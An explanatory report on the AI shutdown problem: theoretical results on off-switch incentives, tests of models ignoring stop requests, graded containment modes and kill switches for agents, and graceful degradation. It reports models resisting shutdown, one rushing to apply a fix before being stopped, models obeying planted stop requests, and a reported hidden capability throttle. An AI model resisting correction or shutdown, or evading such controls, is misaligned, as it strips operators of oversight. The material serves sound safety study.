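The human in the original paper makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. The probability that she allows an action worth U is 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more erratic decisions. With β = 5, she decides wrongly 12% of the time when ten points are at stake and 45% of the time when only one is. Because she errs less often when more is at stake, the robot has more reason to wait for her decision than if she made mistakes at the same overall rate regardless of the stakes.

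In the model, adding unwarranted uncertainty strengthens the robot's incentive to wait but makes it less useful, so designers can't simply make it doubt everything. The loss in usefulness grows as the robot has more actions to choose from.

The result also assumes that the robot aims at the human's good rather than a goal of its own, that the human knows what the action is worth to her, that the robot loses nothing by asking her, and that her decision is its only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might do better to disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites later work by Milli and colleagues, who found that a system acting on people's underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows their instructions literally. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch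 Game* (2024) shows that when each side knows things the other doesn't, learning more can make the AI defer either more or less.

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) see a related problem in how developers collect training data. Developers usually ask people which of two answers is better, without letting them reply that they can't compare the two. Someone who has to choose anyway may choose differently next time, so a sensible person can look erratic. In their version of the game, a robot that has no doubt about that person's preferences would then never leave the decision to that person.

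### Thornley's shutdown theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley asked whether an agent could be useful and also leave its shutdown button alone. Thorstad (2026) sets out the argument in detail in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The agent can leave the button alone, or it can make someone less or more likely to press it. Thornley proved that the agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will try to get the button pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen afterward.

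Most of the assumptions are standard consistency conditions. For example, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Another assumption is that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself.

A second theorem makes this a practical problem. As Benavoli and colleagues summarise it, an agent that discriminates between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether the button is pressed.

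Thorstad objects that Thornley's theorem concerns what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop, and that a request can change what it prefers. His dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting on a walk than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request is evidence that carrying on may do harm, and an agent that cares about people's wishes won't regard ignoring one as neutral. Thorstad concludes that the theorem doesn't show that agents would resist shutdown when about to cause a catastrophe. Showing that would require assuming that they badly misunderstood human preferences or hardly cared about them.

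The objection weakens the theorem as an argument about catastrophes, but it is less reassuring for operators. It depends on training having produced an agent that understands requests and cares about them. Operators also need to stop agents for much smaller faults, where an agent could more easily conclude that everyone wanted it to finish the job first.

Thornley proposes giving the agent incomplete preferences, so that it prefers one outcome to another only if it runs for the same length of time in both. Such an agent prefers an hour of good work to an hour of poor work but has no preference between running for one hour and running for three.

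Having no preference is different from being indifferent. Someone who is exactly indifferent between two jobs will take whichever offers an extra dollar, but someone who can't decide between becoming a nurse or a carpenter will probably still be undecided after such an offer. Similarly, a slightly better prospect doesn't give Thornley's agent a reason to prolong its run, so this approach doesn't need the exact balance that makes compensation fragile.

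In 2026, Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained agents of this kind to collect coins in small simulated grids. An agent could press a button to postpone its shutdown. Training rewarded it for choosing evenly between short and long runs, and for collecting as many coins as possible in the time it had. The agents came close to the best possible score on both.

Thorstad thinks neutrality sacrifices too much performance. In his example, a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button. An ordinary agent learns to press it every time, so that it can collect both coins. A perfectly neutral agent presses it only half the time. He calls this loss of performance a "safety tax". How much it matters depends on the job. If the operator decides how long an agent runs, an agent that doesn't try to run longer loses little performance. A robot that ought to recharge before its battery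 runs out would lose more.

### Giving the stop command absolute priority

Developers might instead give the system a large bonus for obeying a stop. Benavoli and colleagues show why no fixed bonus is large enough. Suppose obeying earns 100 points and each completed task earns 10. The system earns more by stopping if five tasks remain, since they are worth only 50 points, but more by continuing if eleven remain, since they are worth 110. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because the total is infinite whether the work is good or poor, so the reward no longer distinguishes between them.

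One proposal is to rank the robot's options lexicographically, the way a dictionary orders words. The robot first compares options by whether they comply with the operator's instruction about shutdown, and compares them by how well they do the task only if they tie. No amount of work can then outweigh an instruction to stop. If the operator hasn't asked for a stop, staying on ranks first, so the robot also has no reason to cause a stop.

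Absolute rules often fail because outcomes are uncertain. Any car journey carries a small risk of killing someone, so a robot with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive at all. Benavoli and colleagues think a stop command is easier to handle because its meaning is fairly clear and people can prepare for the consequences. For example, a qualified pilot can take over when an autopilot switches off. Absolute obedience to a stop command is therefore safe only if something outside the system can make the situation safe.

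Getting such a ranking into a trained system is difficult. If the training examples don't record whether the operator wanted a stop, the system may learn a general preference for shutting down or for staying on, whichever is more common in the data. Benavoli and colleagues would therefore build the ranking in and let the system learn only its preferences about the task. That would be hard with a language model, which has no separate list of values for a developer to edit.

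*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also ranks obedience and access to the off switch above the task. But it proves that accepting correction and benefiting people are logically independent. An agent that always stops when told to may have done harm before it is told, and it will also obey mistaken orders.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and behaviour the company aims for in training. In it, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine the ability of the people legitimately in charge to correct, retrain or shut down their AI systems. Claude may object, and may decline to take part in something it considers seriously wrong, but it should not resist through deception, sabotage or escape.

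Anthropic wants Claude to accept interruption because training is imperfect and a model could have harmful values without being aware of it. This resembles the uncertainty in the off-switch game. But Anthropic does not want Claude's acceptance to depend on doubts about its own judgement, which avoids the problem of a robot that resists being switched off because it is overconfident. Anthropic gives safety a very high priority, but asks Claude to weigh its priorities together rather than use lower ones only to break ties.

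In 2025 versions of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI told the models not to adopt self-preservation or avoiding shutdown as goals of their own. OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026 and made faithfulness to human intent its foundation, within boundaries set by the company and subject to human oversight.

### What models do when told to stop

Some models have resisted shutdown in tests. Thorstad cautions against drawing broad conclusions from the most comprehensive of these studies. The study used one kind of task, with nothing harmful at stake, and most of the resistance that persisted after explicit instructions came from one of the 13 models. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that clearer instructions removed the resistance in three leading models.

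Models resist much less often in more ordinary situations. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into records of coding work and gave seven models a way to check that each request came from an authorised operator. They ran 21,000 tests on each of three sets of tasks. The models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one standard set of coding problems, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers.

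The rate varied widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 failed to comply in at most 0.3% of cases in any set, while Qwen 3.8 27B, a model with freely available weights, failed in 11.7% of cases in one set. Some replies gave reasons for continuing, such as that the task was nearly finished. One model, told to stop because it had used 95% of its budget of tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out.

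Being able to verify the request made a large difference. On one set of tasks, Fable 5's non-compliance was zero when it could verify the sender and 23% in a smaller set of runs when it could not. Suspicion can also protect a model from false stop requests. When the researchers planted such requests in files that the models had to read, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Fable 5 in one. When models can't check who is asking, those that obey their operator more readily also tend to be easier for a stranger to stop.

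These tests measure only how a system responds to a request it has already received. As Biyani and colleagues note, a system that persuaded its operator never to ask would score as fully compliant. The tests also cover only software work and goals the model received as part of the task, so they can't show how a model would act on a harmful goal acquired in training.

Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. For the developer sessions, the stop request itself raised the average estimate, from 43% before the request to 79% once the transcript included it.

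### A stop that doesn't need the system's agreement

Even a low rate of non-compliance matters when many agents are running. If 1.4% of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that shared a message board before the Hugging Face intrusion had ignored an order to stop, about 17 would have carried on. Perez sees real progress on the problem of resistance but no robust engineering solution. Even when a model agrees to stop, the harness still has to end the run and cut off access, because the agreement is only text. In the tests by Biyani and colleagues, a reply agreeing to terminate did not establish that any program had shut down for good.

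A willing agent can still make a controlled stop smoother, because it may have information that the harness lacks, such as which customer records exist only in the new copy of a database it is moving. If the agent asks for more time, a person can decide whether to grant it, but the request alone shouldn't extend the time limit.

Developers also need to look for avoidance that no stop test would reveal. The warehouse robot would have passed every test of its off switch. Its owner could have discovered the problem only by noticing that the robot went outside less and less often as training went on.

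## What should lie between full operation and shutdown?

If the owner of the warehouse robot discovers that it avoids going outside, they have little reason to shut it down, because it still sorts boxes well. Many faults in AI systems call for a response but don't justify losing the whole service. If the only control is an on/off switch, the operator will sensibly leave the system running until the evidence justifies a shutdown.

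In an invented example, an agent pays a company's suppliers. It reads the invoices that arrive by email, matches each one to an order and pays it through the company's bank. It pays about 25 invoices an hour, or 200 a day, averaging $1,000 each. A malfunction would send $50,000 to the wrong accounts (H), and a false shutdown would cost $20,000 in late fees and overtime (C). By the formula C/(C + H), shutting down has the lower expected cost once the probability of a malfunction exceeds 20,000/70,000, or 29%.

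Suppose the operator can also make the agent ask a person before its riskier payments. This costs $200 and would prevent $40,000 of the harm, so it is worth doing when the chance of harm is above 200/40,200, or about 0.5%. If the odds start at 1 to 999 and double with each warning sign, as before, the operator turns on approvals after three signs, whereas with only the off switch the operator would have waited for nine.

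An operator who has a milder mode available should also shut the agent down less often. With approvals already on, shutting down would prevent only another $10,000 of harm and cost another $19,800, so it is worthwhile only when the probability of a problem is above 66%, which takes eleven signs. However, approvals may catch less than the operator believes, in which case the extra wait is a mistake.

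### A ladder for the invoice agent

In *MI9*, a framework from researchers at Barclays and Columbia University, Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025) explain why finance needs milder modes than shutdown. Shutting down a trading agent halfway through its work may leave the bank exposed to a loss that the next trade would have offset. Blocking an agent that monitors risk could leave a whole trading desk unsupervised. They propose four levels: closer monitoring with human checks on risky decisions, a ban on new plans, removal of particular tools, and isolation.

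The 2026 Singapore Consensus asks developers to build such graded steps, along with a way to redirect an agent without ending the job. The organisations that use the agent should decide when to apply each step, in proportion to how serious the anomaly is. The invoice agent could have seven graded modes.

Slowing the agent down is the mildest step between full operation and shutdown. If it makes five payments an hour instead of 25, a fault that misdirects every payment does a fifth of the damage in the same time. Everything still works and the logs stay complete, though a backlog builds up. A lower speed doesn't limit the size of each payment, so the harness should cap the amount too. Wang and colleagues suggest a similar limit on the size of a trading agent's positions when its behaviour has drifted.

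In approval mode, the agent prepares payments and a person confirms them. This prevents any wrong payment that the person recognises, though a convincing forgery can still fool them. The refusals also provide a record of what the agent is getting wrong. But if each check takes two minutes, 200 payments take nearly seven hours, and people who face that many requests start to approve them without looking. Asking only about large payments and payments to new or changed bank accounts might leave 20 a day, or 40 minutes of work.

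One of MI9's rules requires a manager's approval within 60 seconds of a request for a bank transfer and flags a violation if none comes. The harness should also hold the transfer until the manager approves it, because flagging a missing approval doesn't recover the money.

With read-only access, the agent can still match invoices and draft the day's payments, but staff have to enter them. A fault can no longer cause a new payment or alter a supplier's record. The drafts are good evidence of how well the agent is working, since staff can compare them with what they would have paid themselves. But payments the agent has already scheduled at the bank will still go out. The agent can also still leak what it reads if it has any way to send messages.

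Sometimes a single ability causes the trouble. If forged emails have led the agent to change suppliers' bank details, the operator can remove its ability to change them and let it keep paying accounts that staff have verified. Removing one ability disrupts less than read-only access does, so the modes don't form a strict order. The accounting system will log any further attempts to change bank details, which helps investigators.

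The harness should tell the model when a tool has been withdrawn, because otherwise the model may treat the refused calls as a temporary error and keep retrying. An agent that loses one tool may also reach the same result another way, so the operator has to revoke every credential that permits the action. Wang and colleagues also propose applying the restriction to any sub-agents.

Isolation cuts a running agent off from networks and other agents, so it can't leak data or pass a forged instruction to, say, the agent that orders stock. The isolated agent can still analyse documents it already holds. In MI9, it also gets realistic but fake replies to its tool calls, which lets investigators see what it would have done. Its history then contains payments that never happened, and the operator has to discard that history before putting the agent back to work, or suppliers will go unpaid. Isolation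 also breaks contact with any outsider who was directing the agent, which may make that person harder to trace.

Suspension halts all of the agent's work but preserves the conversation, files and list of pending tasks. New invoices wait, scheduled payments still go out, and the agent's credentials stay valid unless someone revokes them.

Termination ends the harness and every program it has started, and revokes the credentials. It suits cases where the harness itself may be compromised. It destroys anything held only in memory, which may include the explanation of the fault, so the operator should save a copy first if there is time. Even termination can't recall money that has left the bank or stop a copy of the agent running on someone else's computer.

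The company should decide beforehand what triggers each mode, who may impose it and what would justify lifting it. These rules are one possibility:

| Mode | Trigger | Who may impose it | What to show before lifting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower, with a cap on amounts | Twice the usual payments for that day of the month | Monitoring software or any accounts clerk | The extra invoices match real orders |
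| Approval for risky payments | Eight mismatched invoices in a day | Monitoring software or any clerk | Three or fewer mismatches a day, three days running |
| No changes to bank details | A change that rests only on an email | Monitoring software or any clerk | Staff have phoned the supplier on a number they already had |
| Read-only | A payment to a wrong account | Any clerk | Someone has fixed the cause, and a week of drafts matches what staff paid |
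| Isolation | Signs of leaking data or outside instructions | Monitoring software or security staff | Investigators have found and closed the way in |
| Suspension | Nobody can explain what the agent is doing | Any clerk | An explanation, and a fresh check of pending tasks |
| Termination | The harness or its credentials may be compromised | Security staff or the finance director | A clean installation with new credentials |

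The operator also has to be able to skip the milder levels. Wang and colleagues reserve emergency termination for critical violations that those levels have failed to contain, which is a poor rule when an agent is losing money every minute. For a financial agent that misroutes transactions, a guide to kill switches from the technology publisher TechTarget instead suggests disabling the agent and blocking all its access until staff have restored the last configuration known to work and investigated further.

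There is little evidence on how well such ladders work. Wang and colleagues tested MI9 on 1,033 scenarios written by a language model, and a language model also judged the results. MI9 detected 99.8% of the violations but blocked only 58% of the attempts as they happened. The main results don't compare the four levels, so they can't show whether a milder one would have been enough.

### Easy to enter, slow to leave

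Anyone who works with the invoice agent should be able to put it into approval mode with one tap, because doing so by mistake wastes only $200. Lifting a restriction by mistake is worse, because the harm resumes and staff may be less alert, thinking someone has solved the problem. The person who lifts a restriction should therefore have to give a reason, and preferably shouldn't be the manager whose targets suffer from the backlog.

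The threshold for leaving a mode should also be stricter than the one for entering it. Suppose an agent that is working properly wrongly accepts an average of two mismatched invoices a day, and approval mode begins when the day's count reaches eight. If the errors are independent, chance alone will trigger the mode only about once in 900 working days.

Suppose a fault raises the average to eight. If the mode ended whenever the count dropped below eight, it would end on 45% of days, and the agent would keep going in and out of it with the fault still there. If ending the mode instead required three consecutive days with three or fewer mismatches, a faulty agent would have about a one in 13,000 chance of passing in any given three days, while a healthy one would have a 63% chance. Engineers call such a gap between thresholds hysteresis. Thermostats use it to avoid switching the heating on and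 off every minute.

An absence of errors can be misleading in the stricter modes. A read-only agent can't make a wrong payment even if it is faulty, so operators have to judge it by its drafts. They should also restore its permissions in steps. An agent that has produced good drafts for a week could next make small payments with approval, because drafting doesn't test whether it handles a failed bank transfer properly.

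### When the control link fails

The harness usually gets the current mode from a separate control service. If the agent carries on when the connection between them breaks, the operator can't restrict it during the outage, and anyone who wants to keep it running has a reason to cut the connection. If the agent halts at once, every network fault causes an unnecessary stop.

TechTarget recommends switching to a locked or limited mode. For the invoice agent, the control service could grant payment permission for ten minutes at a time. If the link fails, the agent makes about four more payments at most, then switches to read-only mode and continues drafting. Permission that lasted all day could allow 200 payments. Very short outages would often have no effect.

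The choice depends on what the agent does. An agent that keeps a pump steady may have to keep running. Wang and colleagues face a similar choice when records of an agent's actions arrive too late for MI9 to put them in order. They would rather miss an occasional violation than halt legitimate work, because they think halting it is often the worse mistake. That is reasonable for an agent that answers questions about stock levels, but less so for one that makes payments, because money sent to a fraudster is hard to recover.

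### Where a restriction can act, and who controls it

The company doesn't control everything its agent depends on. *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 analysis by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes several levels where someone can intervene, from chips and buildings to software and networks. Each level has one or more owners with the technical power to act, and they may not be the system's developer. Actions at each level can be narrow or broad. At the network level, an owner can block one address or cut the connections between many. At the infrastructure level, the owner can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre.

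For the invoice agent, the levels might look like this:

| Place | Who controls it | Narrow action | Broad action | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account | Bank and finance director | Block new payees | Freeze all payments | Changes to supplier records |
| Accounting system | Company's IT staff | Remove one permission | Disable the agent's login | Payments already at the bank |
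| Harness | Company or its software supplier | Pause one task | End every task | Scheduled payments, agents on other servers |
| Model service | Model's developer or a cloud company | Refuse one customer's requests | Withdraw the model from everyone | Scheduled payments, or the same harness with another model |
| Network | Company or internet provider | Block one address | Disconnect the office | Programs running inside the office |
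| Data centre | Cloud company | Disconnect one chip | Cut the power | Anything hosted elsewhere |

No single measure in the table stops everything. If the model's developer refuses the company's requests, the model can't propose any new payments, but the bank will still send the ones already scheduled. Freezing the bank account stops payments, but the agent goes on changing supplier records, and those changes may misdirect payments once the account reopens. The bank is the best place to stop payments, and the accounting system is the best place to protect the records.

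Some products let users choose how much to stop. MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). It blocks the credentials the agent needs, so it only works for services that check them.

Owners who have no suitable way to restrict an AI system narrowly have to restrict it broadly. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Perez reports that Anthropic had no way to sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Access returned in stages, ending with worldwide release on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter to block a known way around the models' safeguards. US congressman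 Lieu objects that the government had no graduated options, and his AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to throttle their most powerful models as well as shut them off.

Feldgoise and colleagues at CSET suggest asking where an incident comes from, what is the least disruptive action that will stop it, who controls the means of taking that action and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. A company can answer most of these questions for its invoice agent in advance, including finding the bank's out-of-hours number. The answers are harder to find when an agent has escaped without its operator's knowledge. The researchers expect that case to need a combination of broader measures and more coordination between owners.

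*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) sets out escalating responses to incidents on that scale. The first steps are monitoring more closely, isolating particular systems and using other AI systems as a countermeasure. Later steps are shutting down parts of the network, denying access to computing power and coordinating an international response.

### Off-switches in chips

Some researchers want to build the stop into AI chips, so that it still works if the chips are stolen or moved abroad. The think tank CNAS (2024) proposed operating licences that the manufacturer or a regulator would have to renew periodically. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes how to enforce such licences with thousands of security blocks (small circuits) spread across each chip.

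Each block generates a random number and sends it to the licence issuer, probably through the chip's owner. The issuer returns a digitally signed licence that is valid only for that number, so nobody can reuse an old one. The block checks the signature and then adds to a stored allowance. This allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on and falls by one with each authorised operation. When it runs out, the block stops doing its share of the chip's work, such as routing data. To bypass this, a thief would have to disable most of the blocks without breaking the circuits around them. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add about 0.5% to the transistor count of a chip like Nvidia's H100, which has 80 billion.

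The chip halts unless it keeps receiving permission, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place. This permission works like the invoice agent's ten-minute one, except that Petrie suggests licences lasting days, to leave time to repair a broken connection. Refusing a new licence could therefore take days to take effect, and would then stop everything on the chip. This might help against a secret data centre, but it would be too slow to stop an agent that is misdirecting payments now.

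The scheme is still a proposal. Petrie expects new hardware to take years to design and manufacture, and longer to replace the chips already in use. The leading chip designers would also have to cooperate. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) outlined an earlier version that changes only the chip's built-in software. Some existing chips might support it within a year, but it would be more vulnerable to hardware tampering.

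*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a feasibility review from April, ranks on-chip metering of computation as the most technically ambitious of the monitoring proposals. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists resisting tampering, possibly by governments, and protecting chip owners' privacy among the open problems. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) mentions a milder hardware measure, limiting the connections between chips. This would hinder large training runs more than small jobs, because large runs need many chips to exchange data quickly.

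### Stock-market circuit breakers

US stock exchanges have used graduated trading halts, called circuit breakers, since 1988. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, on the US government's investor site, summarises the current rules, which are based on the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies. If the index falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading halts across the market for 15 minutes. A 13% fall brings another 15-minute halt, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. Falls of 7% or 13% from 3:25 p.m. onward don't halt trading.

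The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) explains that the exchanges needed several attempts to find these levels. They first set the thresholds as fixed point falls in the Dow Jones index, which became smaller in percentage terms as share prices rose. On 27 October 1997, a fall of only 4.5% halted trading at 2:36 p.m. The market reopened at 3:06, and 24 minutes later it fell to the next threshold and closed for the day. The consensus afterwards was that the thresholds were too low, and that having them so close together may have encouraged selling. The exchanges raised them to 10%, 20% and 30%. In May 2010, the Dow fell about 9% and recovered within minutes without triggering a halt, so the exchanges lowered the thresholds to the current levels.

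The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. On 16 March the index reached the threshold one second after the market opened. The system halted more than 9,000 stocks on time each day, but related markets stopped later, even though the institutions were well rehearsed and had an open telephone line between them. The Chicago exchange that trades futures on the index had to halt trading by hand about a minute later, and roughly 4,400 contracts traded in those gaps. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that had gone through after the halts.

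#### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

A known threshold for halting trading may speed up the fall it is meant to interrupt. Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, showed in a theoretical model that traders may trade earlier to beat a halt and move from the main market to a smaller one. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, call this rush a "magnet effect". In their model, investors fear being stuck with shares they can't sell, so some sell early and push the price closer to the threshold.

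The model was compared with trading in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached the threshold for a trading halt, prices swung more, further falls became more likely and trading increased. This fits the magnet effect, but a market near a halt has also just fallen sharply, so it is hard to separate the effect of fearing a halt from that of fearing further losses.

China's experience also suggests that thresholds can backfire. Vereckey recounts in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that China introduced a 5% threshold for halting trading in January 2016, and quickly abolished it after it was triggered on two of the first four days. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts delayed price discovery, the process by which trading settles on a price, and contributed to larger price swings.

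The US trading halts of March 2020 suggest that thresholds don't attract prices. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group argues that if they did, the index should have kept falling towards the next threshold, a 13% loss, after trading resumed. It fell further on all four days but stopped at losses of between 8% and 12.2%. WFE, the exchanges' international trade group, found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts and that prices steadied afterwards. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found larger price swings immediately after reopening, but also more buying of the stocks that had fallen hardest.

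Exchanges have an interest in defending their own rules, and four halts in ten days are a small sample. Still, the findings are compatible, because a rush seems most likely when the threshold is within the market's ordinary swings and the next halt would last the rest of the day, as in 1997. Traders have less reason to panic when the threshold is distant and the halt is short.

#### What carries over to AI systems

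The invoice agent's thresholds should also be well outside its normal variation and far apart from one another. An absolute limit on daily payments would go out of date as the company grew, as the Dow's point limits did. The finance professor Hui Chen told Vereckey that regulators should look for direct evidence of disorder and not rely on price alone. A jump in the number of payments may only mean it is the end of the month, whereas payments to recently changed bank accounts are more direct evidence of trouble.

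The automatic reopening used in markets wouldn't work for AI agents. A 15-minute trading halt gives investors time to gather information and place new orders, but a faulty agent will still be faulty after 15 minutes unless someone repairs it. Markets also have a single public index that a computer can check every second, and few agents have any comparable measure of harm.

This research is about investors, so it is unclear whether there would be a rush before a restriction. Employees who know that read-only mode is coming might push urgent invoices through first, or split a large one to stay under a limit. The company can discourage this by keeping a quick manual route for urgent payments. An automatic restriction should also take effect without a countdown, so that neither the staff nor the agent has time to act first.

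### Can a kill switch contain an AI incident?

Several critics think that kill switches are the wrong tool. Smith (2026), in *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, rejects the kill switch but not containment. There is a good case for this view, since an agent can do its damage before anyone reacts, and its activity may be spread over companies that have never dealt with one another. A switch also can't stop a copy that nobody knows about.

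The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes a more drastic prediction. A central switch could cause a disaster if someone misused it. Petrie's list of possible attacks on chip licensing includes destroying every key that can issue licences, which would permanently disable the chips. He suggests keeping backups in several places and requiring several independent parties to approve a licence. Requiring several approvals protects against a stolen key, but it also gives each party some power to hold up everyone's chips. The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) opposed on-chip switches before Petrie published the design.

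These objections are stronger against a single switch meant to handle every emergency than against many small ones. A company that can block its own agent's payments doesn't create a way to disable anyone else's computers. It can also combine containment with stops. Limits that are always in force reduce the damage an agent can do before anyone notices, and a stop ends whatever gets past them. If the invoice agent's bank never lets it send more than $50,000 an hour (twice its normal rate) or pay an account that staff haven't verified, those limits hold even overnight, when nobody is there to stop the agent.

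## What does graceful degradation mean once people depend on the system?

The limits on the invoice agent protect the company's money, but suppliers still expect their payments on time. When an operator restricts an AI system, someone or something else has to take over part of its work, or all of it after a shutdown. If nobody has planned for this, customers and staff have to deal with the disruption, and the person who could stop the system has a good reason to wait.

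### From spacecraft computers to AI services

Engineers developed graceful degradation for computers that had to keep running after something went wrong. During the Apollo 11 moon landing in July 1969, unneeded signals from a radar took up some of the guidance computer's time, and it ran out of room for new jobs. Its programmers had prepared for overload, so the computer raised an alarm, restarted almost instantly and resumed the jobs that steered the spacecraft, dropping less important ones such as refreshing a display. This happened several times during the descent, and the astronauts landed safely.

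In 1975 the engineers Borgerson and Freitas published a reliability model that compared "gracefully degrading" computers with ones that kept spare parts on standby. A gracefully degrading computer uses all its working parts at once and slows down when one fails. A standby spare can restore full speed, but it sits idle until something breaks and may turn out to be faulty too. A backup AI model carries the same risk, but an operator who sends it 2% of requests every day will find out early if it has stopped working.

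To plan for graceful degradation, the operator decides the order in which the system will drop its functions, starting with those whose loss would do the least harm, and defines the safe state it will end in. Suppose an online pharmacy has an agent that recommends products, changes deliveries, tells customers where their orders are, and passes reports of wrong medicines to a pharmacist. The agent can stop recommending products first, since nobody suffers without recommendations, then stop changing deliveries, then stop tracking orders. It should keep passing reports to the pharmacist for as long as possible. In the safe state, the agent is off, no order is half changed, and the website shows the pharmacist's phone number.

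This ranking can conflict with the containment modes, which remove the most dangerous abilities first. If the agent can also halt the shipment of a wrong medicine, customers need that ability most, but it also does a lot of harm when it malfunctions. Someone else has to be ready to halt shipments before the pharmacy removes the ability from the agent.

### Failing without telling anyone

If the pharmacy's agent goes down completely, customers lose all its services at once, but they know it and can call the pharmacy. In a silent failure, the agent thanks a customer for reporting a wrong medicine but never passes the report on, so the customer believes a pharmacist is looking into it and doesn't call.

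A service can also keep running at lower quality with no notice to users. Suppose the pharmacy switches to a weaker model whose answers look the same but are wrong more often. Customers will trust those answers as much as before.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with two forms of degradation, one visible to users and one hidden. In the visible form, smaller AI systems called classifiers check each request. If a request seems to concern cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or to be part of an attempt to copy Claude's abilities into a competing model, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user gets a notice. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It had deliberately made the classifiers cautious, so they also diverted harmless questions, but it argued that an answer from Opus 4.8 was far better than a refusal.

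Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 have to arrange the diversion to another model themselves, with either Anthropic's servers or their own program retrying the request. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, a declined request comes back as a successful response with "refusal" as the reason for stopping, not as an error. A harness that looks only for errors could record a declined request as finished work, and the failure would go unnoticed.

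The hidden form applied to requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure used to train large models. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Fable 5 still answered these requests, but with deliberately reduced effectiveness and no notice to the user. Anthropic had disclosed this in a paragraph of a 319-page document and estimated that it affected about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers called it "secret sabotage", and the day after the release the company apologised and said it would make the restriction visible.

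One argument for hiding such a limit is that a notice alerts people who mean to break the rules that they need to try something else. But the policy affected more users than 0.03% of traffic suggests, because anyone who did related work and got a poor answer had to wonder whether it was an ordinary mistake or the limit had caused it.

### What can take over the work

When a system is restricted or withdrawn, the fallback that takes over may be another model, a set of fixed rules, a person or a queue. The service can also refuse the request.

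| Fallback | What it does well | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier or weaker model | Takes on nearly all the work at once | Makes more mistakes, and may share the original's fault |
| Fixed rules | Behave predictably and cost little | Handle only what someone anticipated |
| Person | Can judge an unusual case | Slow, and may be out of practice |
| Queue | Keeps every request | Nothing happens until someone works through it |
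| Refusal | Tells people at once to look elsewhere | Leaves the need unmet |

Switching to a weaker model disrupts the service least, but it suits only requests where a wrong answer does little harm. Suppose the weaker model gets 5% of answers wrong and the pharmacy's usual model gets 1% wrong. At 1,000 requests an hour, that means 50 wrong answers instead of 10. The extra 40 are a nuisance if they concern delivery dates but could injure someone if they concern doses, so questions about doses should go to a pharmacist.

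Switching models also doesn't fix a fault elsewhere in the system. If the harness is broken or an intruder has the credentials, the second model will still use that harness or those credentials. And if both models come from one company, a single outage or order may make both unavailable.

Refusal can be the kindest option when something is urgent. A customer who has taken the wrong tablets is better off being told immediately "we can't help here, call this number" than being put in a queue.

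### Twenty people and a thousand requests

Plans often assign staff to take over if the AI system fails, but don't include how many requests the staff can handle. Suppose a pharmacy's AI agent handles 1,000 requests an hour. If the pharmacy switches it off and sends the requests to 20 staff who can each handle 12 an hour, they will handle 240 in the first hour and leave 760 waiting.

The backlog grows by 760 requests an hour. After four hours it is 3,040, so if staff take requests in order of arrival, someone who writes in then will wait 12 hours and 40 minutes. The wait is the same for a customer who wants a discount code and one who has received the wrong medicine. Serving everyone would take 84 staff.

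The plan therefore has to specify in advance which requests matter most. Suppose that in a typical hour, 100 requests are about the safety of a medicine, 500 ask where an order is, and 400 are about other things. A simple program can look up the 500 orders. The staff answer all 100 safety questions and 140 of the remaining 400 requests, so the backlog grows by 260 an hour instead of 760.

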